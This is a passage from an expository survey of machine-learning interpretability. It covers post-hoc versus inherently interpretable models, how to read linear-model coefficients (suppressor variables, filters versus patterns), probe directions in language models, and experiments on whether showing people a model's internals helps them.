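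Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong is sound for an explanation that acts as a second model, but many explanations do not. An explanation can be incomplete without being false. For example, "swapping the two inputs leaves the output unchanged" is true of the distance network on every input, but nobody could calculate a distance from it. An explanation can also be both exact and shorter than the weights, as the word "distance" is for this network. Rudin allows for this, since she would count a model with an exact, readable account as already interpretable. Her argument therefore does not establish how many large networks have such an account, which the researchers in the previous section disagree about.

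Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that explanations can help doctors without reproducing a model's reasoning. They point out that people rely on human experts, who often cannot describe how they reached a judgment either. They also cite a study in which radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher when the AI system highlighted the parts of an X-ray that had influenced it. This is good evidence that the highlights were useful, but useful explanations can still be unfaithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights showed. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge a study in which people and AI together performed worse with explanations than without them.

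Rudin's evidence on accuracy is also limited, because most of it comes from tables of meaningful quantities, such as age and number of arrests. Fleisher notes that many developers see a clear advantage for neural networks in recognising images and translating text, where the raw inputs are pixels and words. Rudin thought that researchers could build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but in 2018 there was little comparable evidence for language models.

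### Language models built to be interpretable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) later tried to build such language models by forcing most of the weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For several simple tasks, they could then isolate a small group of neurons with understandable connections. Making the weights sparser made the models easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether single weights in these models can be explained without a researcher first choosing a behavior to study. Reading the original weights is attractive partly because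 no added tool can impose its own structure on them.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs took a different approach in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Their model, Steerling-8B, has about eight billion weights. They inserted a layer just before its output that represents named concepts from a library of more than 33,000. Each possible token's score is the exact sum of contributions from these concepts and a remainder they do not cover. A user can therefore see how much a concept raised or lowered a token's score, and can turn that concept up or down.

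Madsen and colleagues found that the added layer reduced performance slightly, and that the reduction did not grow when they trained with more computing power. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is strong evidence against the idea that an interpretable language model must be far weaker. But the exact sum explains only the last step, not how the ordinary network before it works out which concepts apply to a text. A reader who looks only at the ten largest contributions is also using an approximation.

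### Which errors matter for which use

Models like Steerling-8B reduce the need for approximation but do not remove it, so users still have to decide which errors they can accept. Someone who only wants to predict a model's typical outputs can accept a completely wrong account of its inner workings. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) gives the example of astronomers who accurately predicted the movements of the planets for centuries with a theory that put the Earth at the centre. Rare mistakes are also harmless if they are easy to correct, as when a spelling program does not know a technical term. But an explanation is unusable if it is wrong on inputs that the user often meets. For example, the explanation "y = x1 − x2", which scored 95% for the distance network, would be right only 5% of the time if a new source of data put the smaller number first in 95%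 of cases. A later section covers how well readable substitutes for large models handle new kinds of input.

To fix one fault, a developer needs to know its cause and can ignore most of the rest of the model. Fleisher describes an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was mainly detecting snow, because the wolves in its training photographs tended to stand in it. LIME revealed this. It did not explain how the classifier processed fur or ears, and it estimated the influence of snow only roughly, but neither limitation mattered for the repair. The repair would have failed if LIME had identified the wrong cause or missed a second one. For example, if the classifier also relied on pale skies, correcting for snow would have fixed only part of the problem. Developers can often catch such errors by testing the repaired model on huskies in snow and wolves on grass, although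 they also need to check that the repair has not damaged anything else.

Scientists who use a model to learn about the world want to understand the phenomenon it predicts, which Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, distinguishes from understanding the model. Suppose scientists wrongly conclude from an explanation that a medical model relies on a certain protein, and later experiments show that the protein does cause the disease. The error about the model did no harm, because the experiments supplied the evidence. It is more dangerous when an explanation is faithful but the model is wrong about the world. A perfectly faithful explanation of the wolf classifier, for example, would suggest that snow helps to make an animal a wolf. Oh therefore defends approximate explanations only as a source of hypotheses that scientists go on to test, since an error in the explanation leaves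 their conclusion without support if they skip the test.

Neuroscientists face a version of this problem when they use neural networks as models of the brain. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues argue that a model has to be accurate only about the features that researchers attribute to the brain. Nobody claims that a network has as many units as the visual system has neurons, so a mismatch in those numbers doesn't matter. But if researchers claim that the network's layers correspond to successive brain areas, a mismatch between the two is evidence against their claim.

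Ruling out a rare behavior is much harder. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and a simpler substitute agrees with the model on 95% of the inputs and so errs on 500. If the errors fell at random, about five would be on dangerous inputs. But the dangerous inputs may be unusual in ways the substitute handles badly, so it could be wrong on all 100 and right on 9,500 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Even the explanation "this model is always harmless" would be right on 99% of inputs. An auditor would need more than 99% agreement to be sure that the substitute was right about even one dangerous input, and 100% to be sure that it was right about all of them.

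Testing a small random sample may not reveal the problem. A sample of 200 inputs would contain two dangerous ones on average, but about 13% of such samples would contain none. An auditor who knows which inputs are dangerous can solve this by scoring the substitute on them separately, but often the auditor is still trying to find those inputs.

For this use, false alarms are usually harmless, but missed dangers defeat the purpose. Another substitute might mark 600 inputs as dangerous, including all 100 that are and 500 that are not. It would be wrong on 500 inputs, so it would score 95% too. But if someone could prove that it never misses a dangerous input, an auditor could clear the other 9,400 and examine the 600 by hand.

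### Criteria for comparing explanations

Agreement is only one of the properties on which explanations can differ. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case in which two groups of researchers explained how the same model carried out a mathematical task. Both explanations seemed valid, but they could not both be true. To help researchers choose in such cases, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collected criteria from the philosophy of science. The main ones are:

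| Criterion | Question about the explanation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How well does it fit the existing observations? |
| Precision | How much does it rule out? |
| Scope | Does it connect many observations instead of treating each one separately? |
| Simplicity | How short is it, or how few things does it assume? |
| Fruitfulness | How well does it predict new observations? |
| Consistency | Is it free of contradictions? |
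| Falsifiability | Could a test show that it is wrong? |
| Hard to vary | Would every small change make it worse? |
| Lawfulness | Does it draw on general principles? |

They consider falsifiability essential, and treat simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important criteria for choosing between valid explanations. They think current methods often neglect simplicity, scope and general principles.

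The criteria can conflict, most obviously when a more accurate explanation is also longer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as hard to vary if no small change would improve its score, which is calculated by subtracting its complexity from the logarithm of its accuracy. This score could work badly for rare behavior. Suppose a model is harmless in 9,999 of 10,000 observations and dangerous in one. The explanation "harmless, except for one unpredictable case in 10,000" needs about 15 bits of extra information to record when the exception occurred. Describing what triggers the dangerous answer would save those 15 bits, but even two letters of ordinary computer text take up 16, so the explanation that leaves out the trigger scores higher. An auditor could avoid this by collecting many more dangerous examples or giving them extra weight.

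Similar conflicts arise for circuits, the parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a behavior. Researchers want a circuit to behave like the whole model, to keep doing so when they remove the same parts from both, and to contain nothing unnecessary. These goals can conflict when the model has a backup part that works only when the main part fails. A circuit without the backup is smaller and still works normally, but if someone removes the main part, the circuit fails while the model keeps working. In formal proofs about a model's performance, shorter proofs usually give weaker guarantees.

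Researchers also measure simplicity in different ways. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, and researchers usually judge the simplicity of the result by how few features are active at once. That measure can favor autoencoders that split one broad feature into many narrow ones, because fewer features are then active at once even though the list grows. Measuring the total length of the description discourages such splitting.

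Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard all these criteria as signs that an explanation is true, not merely as conveniences for the reader. But simplicity may not be a sign of truth. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that trained networks store large numbers of unrelated facts, a short explanation of everything such a network does is likely to be wrong about many of those facts.

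## What the mathematics of linear models says about reading coefficients

A linear model with two inputs needs no simplified explanation, because two coefficients and a constant are the whole model, but people can still misread it. Each coefficient is exactly how much the output changes when its input rises by one unit and the other stays the same, whatever their values. The size of a coefficient does not establish whether the input carries information about the outcome, though readers often assume that a large coefficient means it does and a coefficient near zero means it does not.

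### Coefficients that cancel noise

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues raised this problem for brain research in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know which parts of the brain take part in a function, while an engineer building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs only accurate predictions. Linear classifiers suit the engineer, but researchers often read their coefficients as if they showed which parts of the brain take part in a function.

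In their first example, one sensor records a brain signal s plus interference d, such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the interference:

x1 = s + d
x2 = d

The best model is x1 − x2, which recovers the brain signal s exactly. For instance, if s = 1 and d = 3, the sensors read 4 and 3, and the output is 1. The coefficients 1 and −1 are equal in size, although the second sensor picks up none of the brain signal.

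The first hidden unit of the distance network has the same two weights as this model. That network uses x2 as one of the two numbers whose distance it computes, while this model uses x2 only to remove noise from x1. To distinguish these roles, a reader would need to know how the inputs vary together as well as the weights.

The coefficient of −1 still describes the model correctly. If someone raised the second reading by 1 and left the first alone, the output would fall by 1. But a real heartbeat reaches both sensors, so when d rises by 1, both readings rise by 1 and the output does not change.

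Statisticians call an input like x2 a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age, when normal blood pressure depends on age. Suppose normal pressure is 100 plus half a person's age, and the risk depends on how far someone is above normal. A good model then subtracts half the person's age from their blood pressure. A reader who saw the negative coefficient on age might conclude that old age protects against the disease, but the disease is equally common at every age. The model gives older people a lower score only in comparison with younger people who have the same blood pressure. Similarly, a large coefficient on gender does not prove that a model's predictions depend on gender, since the model may be removing gender-related variation from another input.

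### A larger coefficient on an uninformative input

In the second example from 2013, the uninformative input gets the larger coefficient. There are two classes, such as two tasks that a volunteer performs. The average readings (x1, x2) are (1.5, 0) in one class and (−1.5, 0) in the other, so x2 behaves identically in both. Within each class, the readings vary according to this covariance matrix, with a semicolon between its rows:

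Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

The numbers 1.02 and 0.15 are the variances of x1 and x2, which measure how widely each spreads around its average. The −0.30 is their covariance, the average product of their deviations from those averages. It is negative because x2 tends to be low when x1 is high.

If both classes follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same covariance matrix and are equally common, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) makes the fewest errors. Its weights are the inverse of the covariance matrix multiplied by the difference between the class averages, which is (3, 0). The determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so

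w = (1/0.063) × [0.15, 0.30; 0.30, 1.02] × (3, 0) ≈ (7.1, 14.3)

which is proportional to (1, 2). The model therefore gives x2 twice the weight of x1.

The larger weight improves accuracy because it cancels noise. Within each class, x1 has a variance of 1.02, while x1 + 2x2 has a variance of 1.02 − 1.20 + 0.60 = 0.42. The gap between the class averages is 3 for both. Adding 2x2 therefore cuts the share of misclassified cases from about 7% to 1%.

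Some of the difference between the coefficients is due to units, since x2 varies much less than x1. Rescaling both inputs to a variance of 1 over all the data changes the coefficients to about 1.81 for x1 and 0.77 for x2. This reverses their order, but the coefficient of x2 is still substantial.

### Turning weights into patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues call the weights a filter, because they extract the signal from the inputs. They contrast the filter with the pattern, which is how strongly the signal shows up in each input. For a model with one output, anyone can recover the pattern, up to its overall scale, by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of all the data, with the classes pooled. In the second example, pooling adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of x1, because the class averages lie 1.5 above and below zero. This gives

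[3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15] × (1, 2) = (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0)

which is proportional to (1, 0). The pattern correctly shows that only x1 differs between the classes.

For models with several outputs, the formula is

A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹

where each column of W holds the weights for one output, Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, Σₛ is the covariance matrix of the outputs, and each column of A is a pattern. The formula treats the data as a linear combination of the model's outputs plus noise. It assumes that the noise is uncorrelated with the outputs and that no output is a linear combination of the others. Haufe and colleagues proved that A is then unique.

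If the inputs are uncorrelated, the correction for a single output only multiplies each coefficient by its input's variance. People can then read from the weights which inputs carry the signal and in which direction. But brain recordings rarely meet this condition.

The correction can also mislead if the model is poor. Suppose s and d in the first example are uncorrelated and each have variance 1, and a badly trained model uses x1 alone. Its weights are (1, 0), but its output still contains the heartbeat, which the second sensor also records. The correction therefore gives (2, 1), which wrongly suggests that the second sensor records s. Haufe and colleagues advise researchers to consider how accurately a model predicts before they interpret its pattern.

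Even with a correct pattern, someone who wants to know how the model would respond to an altered input still needs the weights. For LDA and ordinary least-squares regression with one output, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each input and the true outcome. A researcher could calculate that covariance without training a model, so the pattern describes the data.

To measure how misleading weights can be, Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from 64 sensors, with 10% signal, 60% interference and 30% other noise. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalising large weights raised this to 0.76, and a penalty that sets many weights to zero raised it to 0.65, so sparsity did not solve the problem. The corrected patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. The classifiers also consistently put large weights on a group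 of sensors with no signal, so a significance test would not have exposed the mistake.

Haufe and colleagues found a similar result in real recordings of brain activity from a person relaxing in a parked car, though nobody knew the true pattern. For each of the five patterns they examined, a single electrical source in the brain could account for the pattern almost perfectly (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98), but not for the corresponding weights (0.27 to 0.56).

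### How often weights mislead

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, replied that these examples were special cases with weak signals. They cut recordings from electrodes implanted in a resting epilepsy patient into 116 one-second trials and randomly labeled each trial A or B. They then added an artificial signal to the A trials, in anywhere from 2 to all 38 of the usable channels. This gave them real noise and a signal whose location they knew.

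Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda trained two kinds of linear classifier on signals of different strengths. Channels without a signal seldom ranked among the ten with the largest weights, and none did when the signal was strong. Testing each channel separately, which researchers often treat as the safe alternative, also produced false positives. They concluded that people can sometimes trust weights as a guide to the signal, but conceded it is hard to know when.

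This is good evidence that Haufe's examples are not typical of every dataset. But if 36 of the 38 channels contain a signal, at most two of the top ten can be wrong, and Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda did not vary the correlations between channels, which cause the problem in Haufe's examples.

A stronger signal does not always help, either. If the class averages in the second example were ten times as far apart, LDA would still weight the inputs 1 to 2. The classifiers in the reply, by contrast, are fitted to leave a wide gap between the classes, and when the signal is strong, the widest gap lies almost exactly along the signal. So the reassuring result probably depends on the choice of classifier as well as on the data.

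### Different coefficients, similar predictions

Sometimes many sets of coefficients predict almost equally well. Suppose students take two exams whose scores each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. One model uses only the first exam, with weights (1, 0), and another averages the two, with weights (0.5, 0.5). The covariance of their predictions is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and the variances are 1 and 0.95, so the predictions have a correlation of 0.95/√0.95 ≈ 0.975. Even predictions made with weights (2, −1) have a correlation of 0.93 with the first model's.

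The second exam is irrelevant to the first model's output, as important as the first exam in the second model, and counts against students in the third. All three statements are faithful to their models, but none of them shows how much the second exam reveals about a student. (A later section covers what people actually do when researchers show them coefficients.)

Correlated inputs also make coefficients unstable. In ordinary regression, a correlation of 0.9 between two inputs makes the standard error of each coefficient 1/√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.3 times as large as it would be without the correlation. Training on a new sample could therefore change the coefficients a lot while barely changing most predictions. The models can still give different predictions for unusual students. If a student scores 2 on the first exam and 0 on the second, the first model predicts 2 and the second predicts 1.

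Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed how little the exact coefficients can matter. Dawes and Corrigan put the inputs on a common scale, gave each coefficient the sign they expected and chose its size at random. They built 10,000 such models for each of several prediction problems, and also tried equal weights. The table gives the correlations between predictions and outcomes for three of these problems. Two groups of judges predicted the grades.

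| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (861 patients, 11 inputs) | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades (90 students, 10 inputs) | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings (111 students, 3 inputs) | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Dawes attributes this to a "flat maximum", meaning that small changes to the best weights hardly change the predictions. Even when x1 and x2 are uncorrelated, x1 + 2x2 and 2x1 + x2 have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes estimates that regression may need 15 to 20 cases per input before its coefficients predict new cases better than equal weights do. The first two rows fit this estimate, since regression predicted better than equal weights with 78 patients per input and worse with nine students per input.

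The result depends on knowing the right signs, and it seems to require inputs that are not negatively correlated with one another. It does not apply to the heartbeat example, because x2 is unrelated to the outcome, so it has no obvious sign. If s and d vary equally, equal weights give s + 2d, which has a correlation of only 0.45 with the signal, compared with 0.71 for x1 alone and 1 for the best weights. The exact coefficients matter much more when a model uses some inputs to cancel noise in others, which is also when people are most likely to misread them.

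### Gradients and heat maps

Each hidden unit in a neural network first computes a weighted sum, so its weights can mislead in the same way. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, argue that a method for explaining networks with millions of weights should at least work on a linear model. They tested several popular methods on data built like Haufe's first example.

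The simplest method is the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of coefficients, here (1, −1). DeConvNet and Guided BackProp, two methods for showing which part of an image activated a neuron, return the same coefficients. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the inputs, multiplies each input by its coefficient. When s = 1 and d = 3, it assigns 4 to x1 and −3 to x2. These values add up to the correct output of 1, but they mostly reflect the heartbeat, because the signal contributes only 1 through x1 and nothing through x2.

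None of these methods shows where the signal is, although the gradient describes exactly how the model responds to small changes. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derived similar failures for other methods in a two-input problem with correlated noise. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues include LIME and SHAP among the methods that assign importance to inputs unrelated to the outcome. If LIME fits a linear model perfectly, its explanation matches the model's outputs exactly but can still mislead a reader about which inputs are informative.

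Kindermans and colleagues also tested whether the problem arises in VGG-16, a real image classifier. For each neuron, they estimated the part of the input that carried its signal, subtracted that part, and checked how well a linear formula could still predict the neuron's output from the rest. If the estimate is good, the prediction should be poor. Estimates based on the weights had some success in the first layer, but in higher layers they were barely better than random directions, while Haufe's correction did much better.

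In a second test, they blanked out parts of an image in order of supposed importance and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence in its original answer fell. The linear correction did worse than the weights. The best method used separate patterns for inputs that switch a ReLU unit on and inputs that leave it off. The warning about weights therefore applies to networks more easily than the linear correction does.

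### Directions inside language models

Researchers also train linear classifiers, known as probes, on a network's activations to detect concepts such as truthfulness. They often treat the direction that a probe's weights define in activation space as the direction that represents the concept. But the weights are again a filter, chosen partly to cancel noise.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) compared the weights and patterns of 150 probes on two language models. Each probe predicted whether an activation from the model's step-by-step reasoning would produce the right answer when the researchers patched it into a run without such reasoning. The median cosine similarity between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.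 The weights also changed more than the patterns when the researchers retrained the probes on different questions. The patterns almost exactly matched the difference between the two classes' average activations (cosine similarity 0.99), but this is weaker evidence because the two directions are mathematically identical for an LDA probe.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested whether the best direction for detecting a concept is also the best for steering, which means adding it to the activations to change the model's behavior. They used the LDA formula but added a number λ to each variance in the covariance matrix before inverting it. In Haufe's second example, λ = 0 gives weights in the ratio 1 to 2, and λ = 0.585, the average of the two variances, gives 1 to 0.41. A very large λ gives the direction (1, 0), which is the difference between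 the class averages.

In three language models, detection worked best when λ was near the average variance, and steering worked best when the direction was closer to the difference between the averages. For truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the models' answers only 21–64% as much as the difference between the averages did, with the same side effect on unrelated text. For sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as that difference. An intermediate direction steered 27–56% better, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for detection and steering. They advise checking how well a probe direction steers before using it to steer.

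## Experiments with people who are shown a model's internals

The coefficients of a linear model describe it exactly, though correlated inputs can make them a poor guide to the data. Researchers have to run experiments to learn whether seeing the coefficients helps people do anything better. They usually assign volunteers to groups at random, show the model's internals to only some groups, and give everyone the same task. If the groups perform differently, seeing the internals helped or hindered those people at that task. The comparison cannot establish that an explanation is faithful, because people can benefit from a false explanation, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights showed, and can fail to benefit from a completely accurate one.

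### Apartment prices in New York

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They preregistered all four, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model.

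Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, its number of bathrooms and its distance from the subway. Some participants had a model that used only two of these facts:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Other participants had a model that used all eight features. Both models had the same constant and the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area, and the researchers chose ordinary apartments for which the two predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000. About half of the people with each model saw its coefficients, and the rest saw only its predictions. The four groups therefore got the same advice about these apartments, and only the presentation differed. A fifth group had no model.

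In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised estimating the prices of ten apartments, learning the real price after each estimate. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the two-input model's coefficients were much better than the other groups at guessing its predictions. They could calculate the predictions themselves. For an apartment with two bathrooms and 1,140 square feet, the prediction is $700,000 + $1,140,000 − $260,000 = $1,580,000.

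This did not help them use the model well. Participants would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model's predictions. Yet people who saw two coefficients departed from those predictions about as much as people who had the eight-input model with its coefficients hidden. The researchers had chosen the sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so they could have missed a smaller one. People with any of the models did better on ordinary apartments than people with none.

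The last two apartments were unusual and tested whether people could catch a model's mistake. One was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-input model valued it at $1,516,000, but would have valued the same apartment with one bathroom at $816,000. The eight-input model's valuation was almost the same, and participants saw $1.5 million with either model. An invented apartment has no true price, but this valuation was almost certainly too high, because neither model accounted for how many bathrooms a one-bedroom apartment can use. The other apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model valued it at $1,190,000.

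For the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the model's coefficients stayed closer to its inflated figure than people who did not. This is the opposite of what would be expected from a common argument for transparency, that people who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. For the two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model.

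Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues wondered whether New York's high prices had confused people, so they divided the prices by ten and repeated the experiment with 750 new participants. The results were nearly the same, and participants again failed to correct the price of the three-bathroom apartment.

In both experiments, the people who saw eight coefficients were the least accurate at guessing the model's predictions for ordinary apartments, departed furthest from those predictions, and made the largest errors about the real prices. Showing the coefficients therefore helped people simulate the two-input model but hindered them with the eight-input one. The researchers noticed this pattern only after collecting the data, which makes it weaker evidence than the preregistered results, although it appeared twice. The number of coefficients may not be the only cause. The eight-input model had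 a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, which corrected for overlap with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that participants may have found this confusing or thought it was a mistake.

### The information-overload explanation

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, changed the order of events. Participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew that there would be a model. They then saw the model's predictions and could revise their estimates. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice,

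|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ is the person's first estimate, u₂ is the revised estimate and m is the model's prediction. Someone who moves from $1.0 million to $1.2 million after seeing a prediction of $1.5 million has a weight of advice of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Once again, people who saw two coefficients followed the model no more closely than people who had the hidden eight-input model. Telling people that the predictions came from a human expert made no significant difference either. But this time, people who saw coefficients were no worse than the others at correcting the inflated prices.

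Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons. The first was information overload. The displayed coefficients may have distracted people from the apartment itself, so they overlooked its odd layout. In the third experiment, they had already looked at every apartment without that distraction. The second was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate while their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. People who saw two coefficients had worked out the model's inflated prediction fairly accurately, while those who saw none had guessed lower, apparently because they expected the model to allow for the odd layout.

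The fourth experiment separated the two. All 800 participants had the two-input model, and none had to guess its predictions, which removed that anchor. About half saw a message about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, asking them to take it into account. The researchers used the three-bathroom apartment again and added a more extreme version with only 350 square feet, which the model valued at $1,140,000.

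Among people who did not see the message, those who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated prices than those who did not, so anchoring on a guess cannot fully explain the effect. The message led people to depart further from the model, and the difference between visible and hidden coefficients was no longer significant.

This result supports the overload account. If people had noticed the three bathrooms and trusted the model anyway, pointing out the bathrooms should have made little difference. But the message also told people to act on what they noticed, so it may have reduced misplaced trust as well as directed their attention. For the 350-square-foot apartment, the results were still in the original direction (p = 0.10). "Overload" also seems too strong a term for the effect of seeing two coefficients and a constant. Tracking where participants looked on the screen would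 test the account more directly.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that designers warn users about unusual cases, ask users for their own estimate first, and hide a model's internals until someone requests them. They do not recommend giving up on transparency. They had seen from the coefficient of $350,000 per bathroom how to make the model fail, and invented the three-bathroom apartment to do so. The coefficients were therefore useful to specialists looking for a weakness, even though they hindered laypeople pricing one apartment at a time. All four experiments used laypeople and the same pair of pricing models, so results could also differ for other kinds of users, models and decisions.

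The failures cannot be due to an unfaithful explanation, because the coefficients were the entire model. Explanations of neural networks are rarely this complete, so experiments with them test both whether the explanation is right about the network and whether people can use it.

### Predicting a neural network's answers

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of neural networks. Some networks classified film reviews as positive or negative, and others predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

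The first explanation is LIME's local linear formula. The second, Anchor, gives a rule such as "if the review contains this word, the answer will almost always be the same". The third shows a series of small edits that would reverse the answer. The fourth comes from a specially built network that classifies each input by its similarity to stored examples, called prototypes, and shows the closest one. The fifth combines the other four.

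In many earlier experiments, people saw an explanation of an input and then predicted the model's output on that same input, so the explanation could give the answer away. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem in both kinds of simulation test. In the forward test, students studied explanations of 16 inputs and then predicted the network's answers on different ones. In the counterfactual test, they predicted its answers on altered versions of the explained inputs. Students took each test first without explanations and then with them, so that any improvement would be due to the explanations. Half the network's answers in the forward test were wrong, so a student who always gave the true answer would have scored 50%.

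The 39 completed tests produced 2,166 responses and two clear improvements. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20 points. Prototypes raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, from about 63%, with an interval of roughly 1 to 18 points. The other 18 comparisons showed no clear effect. Both improvements need replication, because 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce one false positive on average by chance. The intervals are also wide enough that some of the other methods may have helped without the experiment detecting it.

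An explanation can be correct and still fail to help people predict a network's answer. In one example, the network classified a film review sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. An altered version replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others, and the network classified it as negative. Anchor's rule applied only to reviews that contained "bittersweet", so it gave no information about the altered sentence. Across the methods, 7 of 13 predictions for the altered sentence were right.

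Hase and Bansal also asked the students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the network's answer. They found no evidence that the ratings predicted whether a student would get the next answer right. For film reviews, they estimated that accuracy at a rating of 5 was between 3 percentage points lower and 5 points higher than at a rating of 4. The combined explanation was among the highest rated but did not clearly help.

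This is a problem for studies that rely on users' opinions. For example, in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists reviewed maps of the image regions behind a model's diagnoses of a muscle disease, then rated their satisfaction with the maps and their trust in the model. Such ratings can show that experts find an explanation plausible, but they are weak evidence that it would help a radiologist predict the model's next diagnosis, and no evidence that it is faithful.

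### Editing fake hotel reviews

Some students in the forward test said they had trouble remembering what the explanations had taught them. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tried to design a study in which explanations would be more likely to help. They recruited 173 people on Mechanical Turk and gave them one test after every two practice examples. Participants could also change the model's input and see the resulting output.

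Participants guessed whether a model would classify a hotel review as genuine or fake. People can barely tell the difference (they are right about 60% of the time), so the participants had few useful preconceptions. One model was a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, and it was right 87.8% of the time. The other was BERT, a language model that Arora and colleagues had trained further to classify the reviews, and it was right 89.8% of the time.

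After each guess, participants had three minutes to make the model less confident in its answer by editing the review. They could not change what the review said about the stay. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but could not add that the staff were unfriendly. During practice, most groups saw highlights on the words that an explanation method scored as important. During testing, the highlights disappeared, but participants could still see how each edit changed the model's confidence.

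For BERT, the researchers tried LIME and integrated gradients, a method that adds up a network's gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. They also trained a linear substitute to copy BERT's answers on about 13,700 other reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them. One group saw highlights based on the substitute's coefficients, and another also saw a list of the substitute's 20 strongest words for each answer. The table gives the averages for BERT, with the guesses taken from practice and testing combined and the other two columns from testing alone.

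| Explanation during practice | Correct guesses | Drop in BERT's confidence (percentage points) | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Substitute's highlights | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| Substitute's highlights and word list | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses, but the word list made people much better at changing BERT's output. Compared with no explanation, the highlights and list together helped by an estimated 14.3 points (95% interval 8.7 to 19.9). The substitute's highlights alone helped by an estimated 5.0 points, with an interval that includes zero (−0.7 to 10.7).

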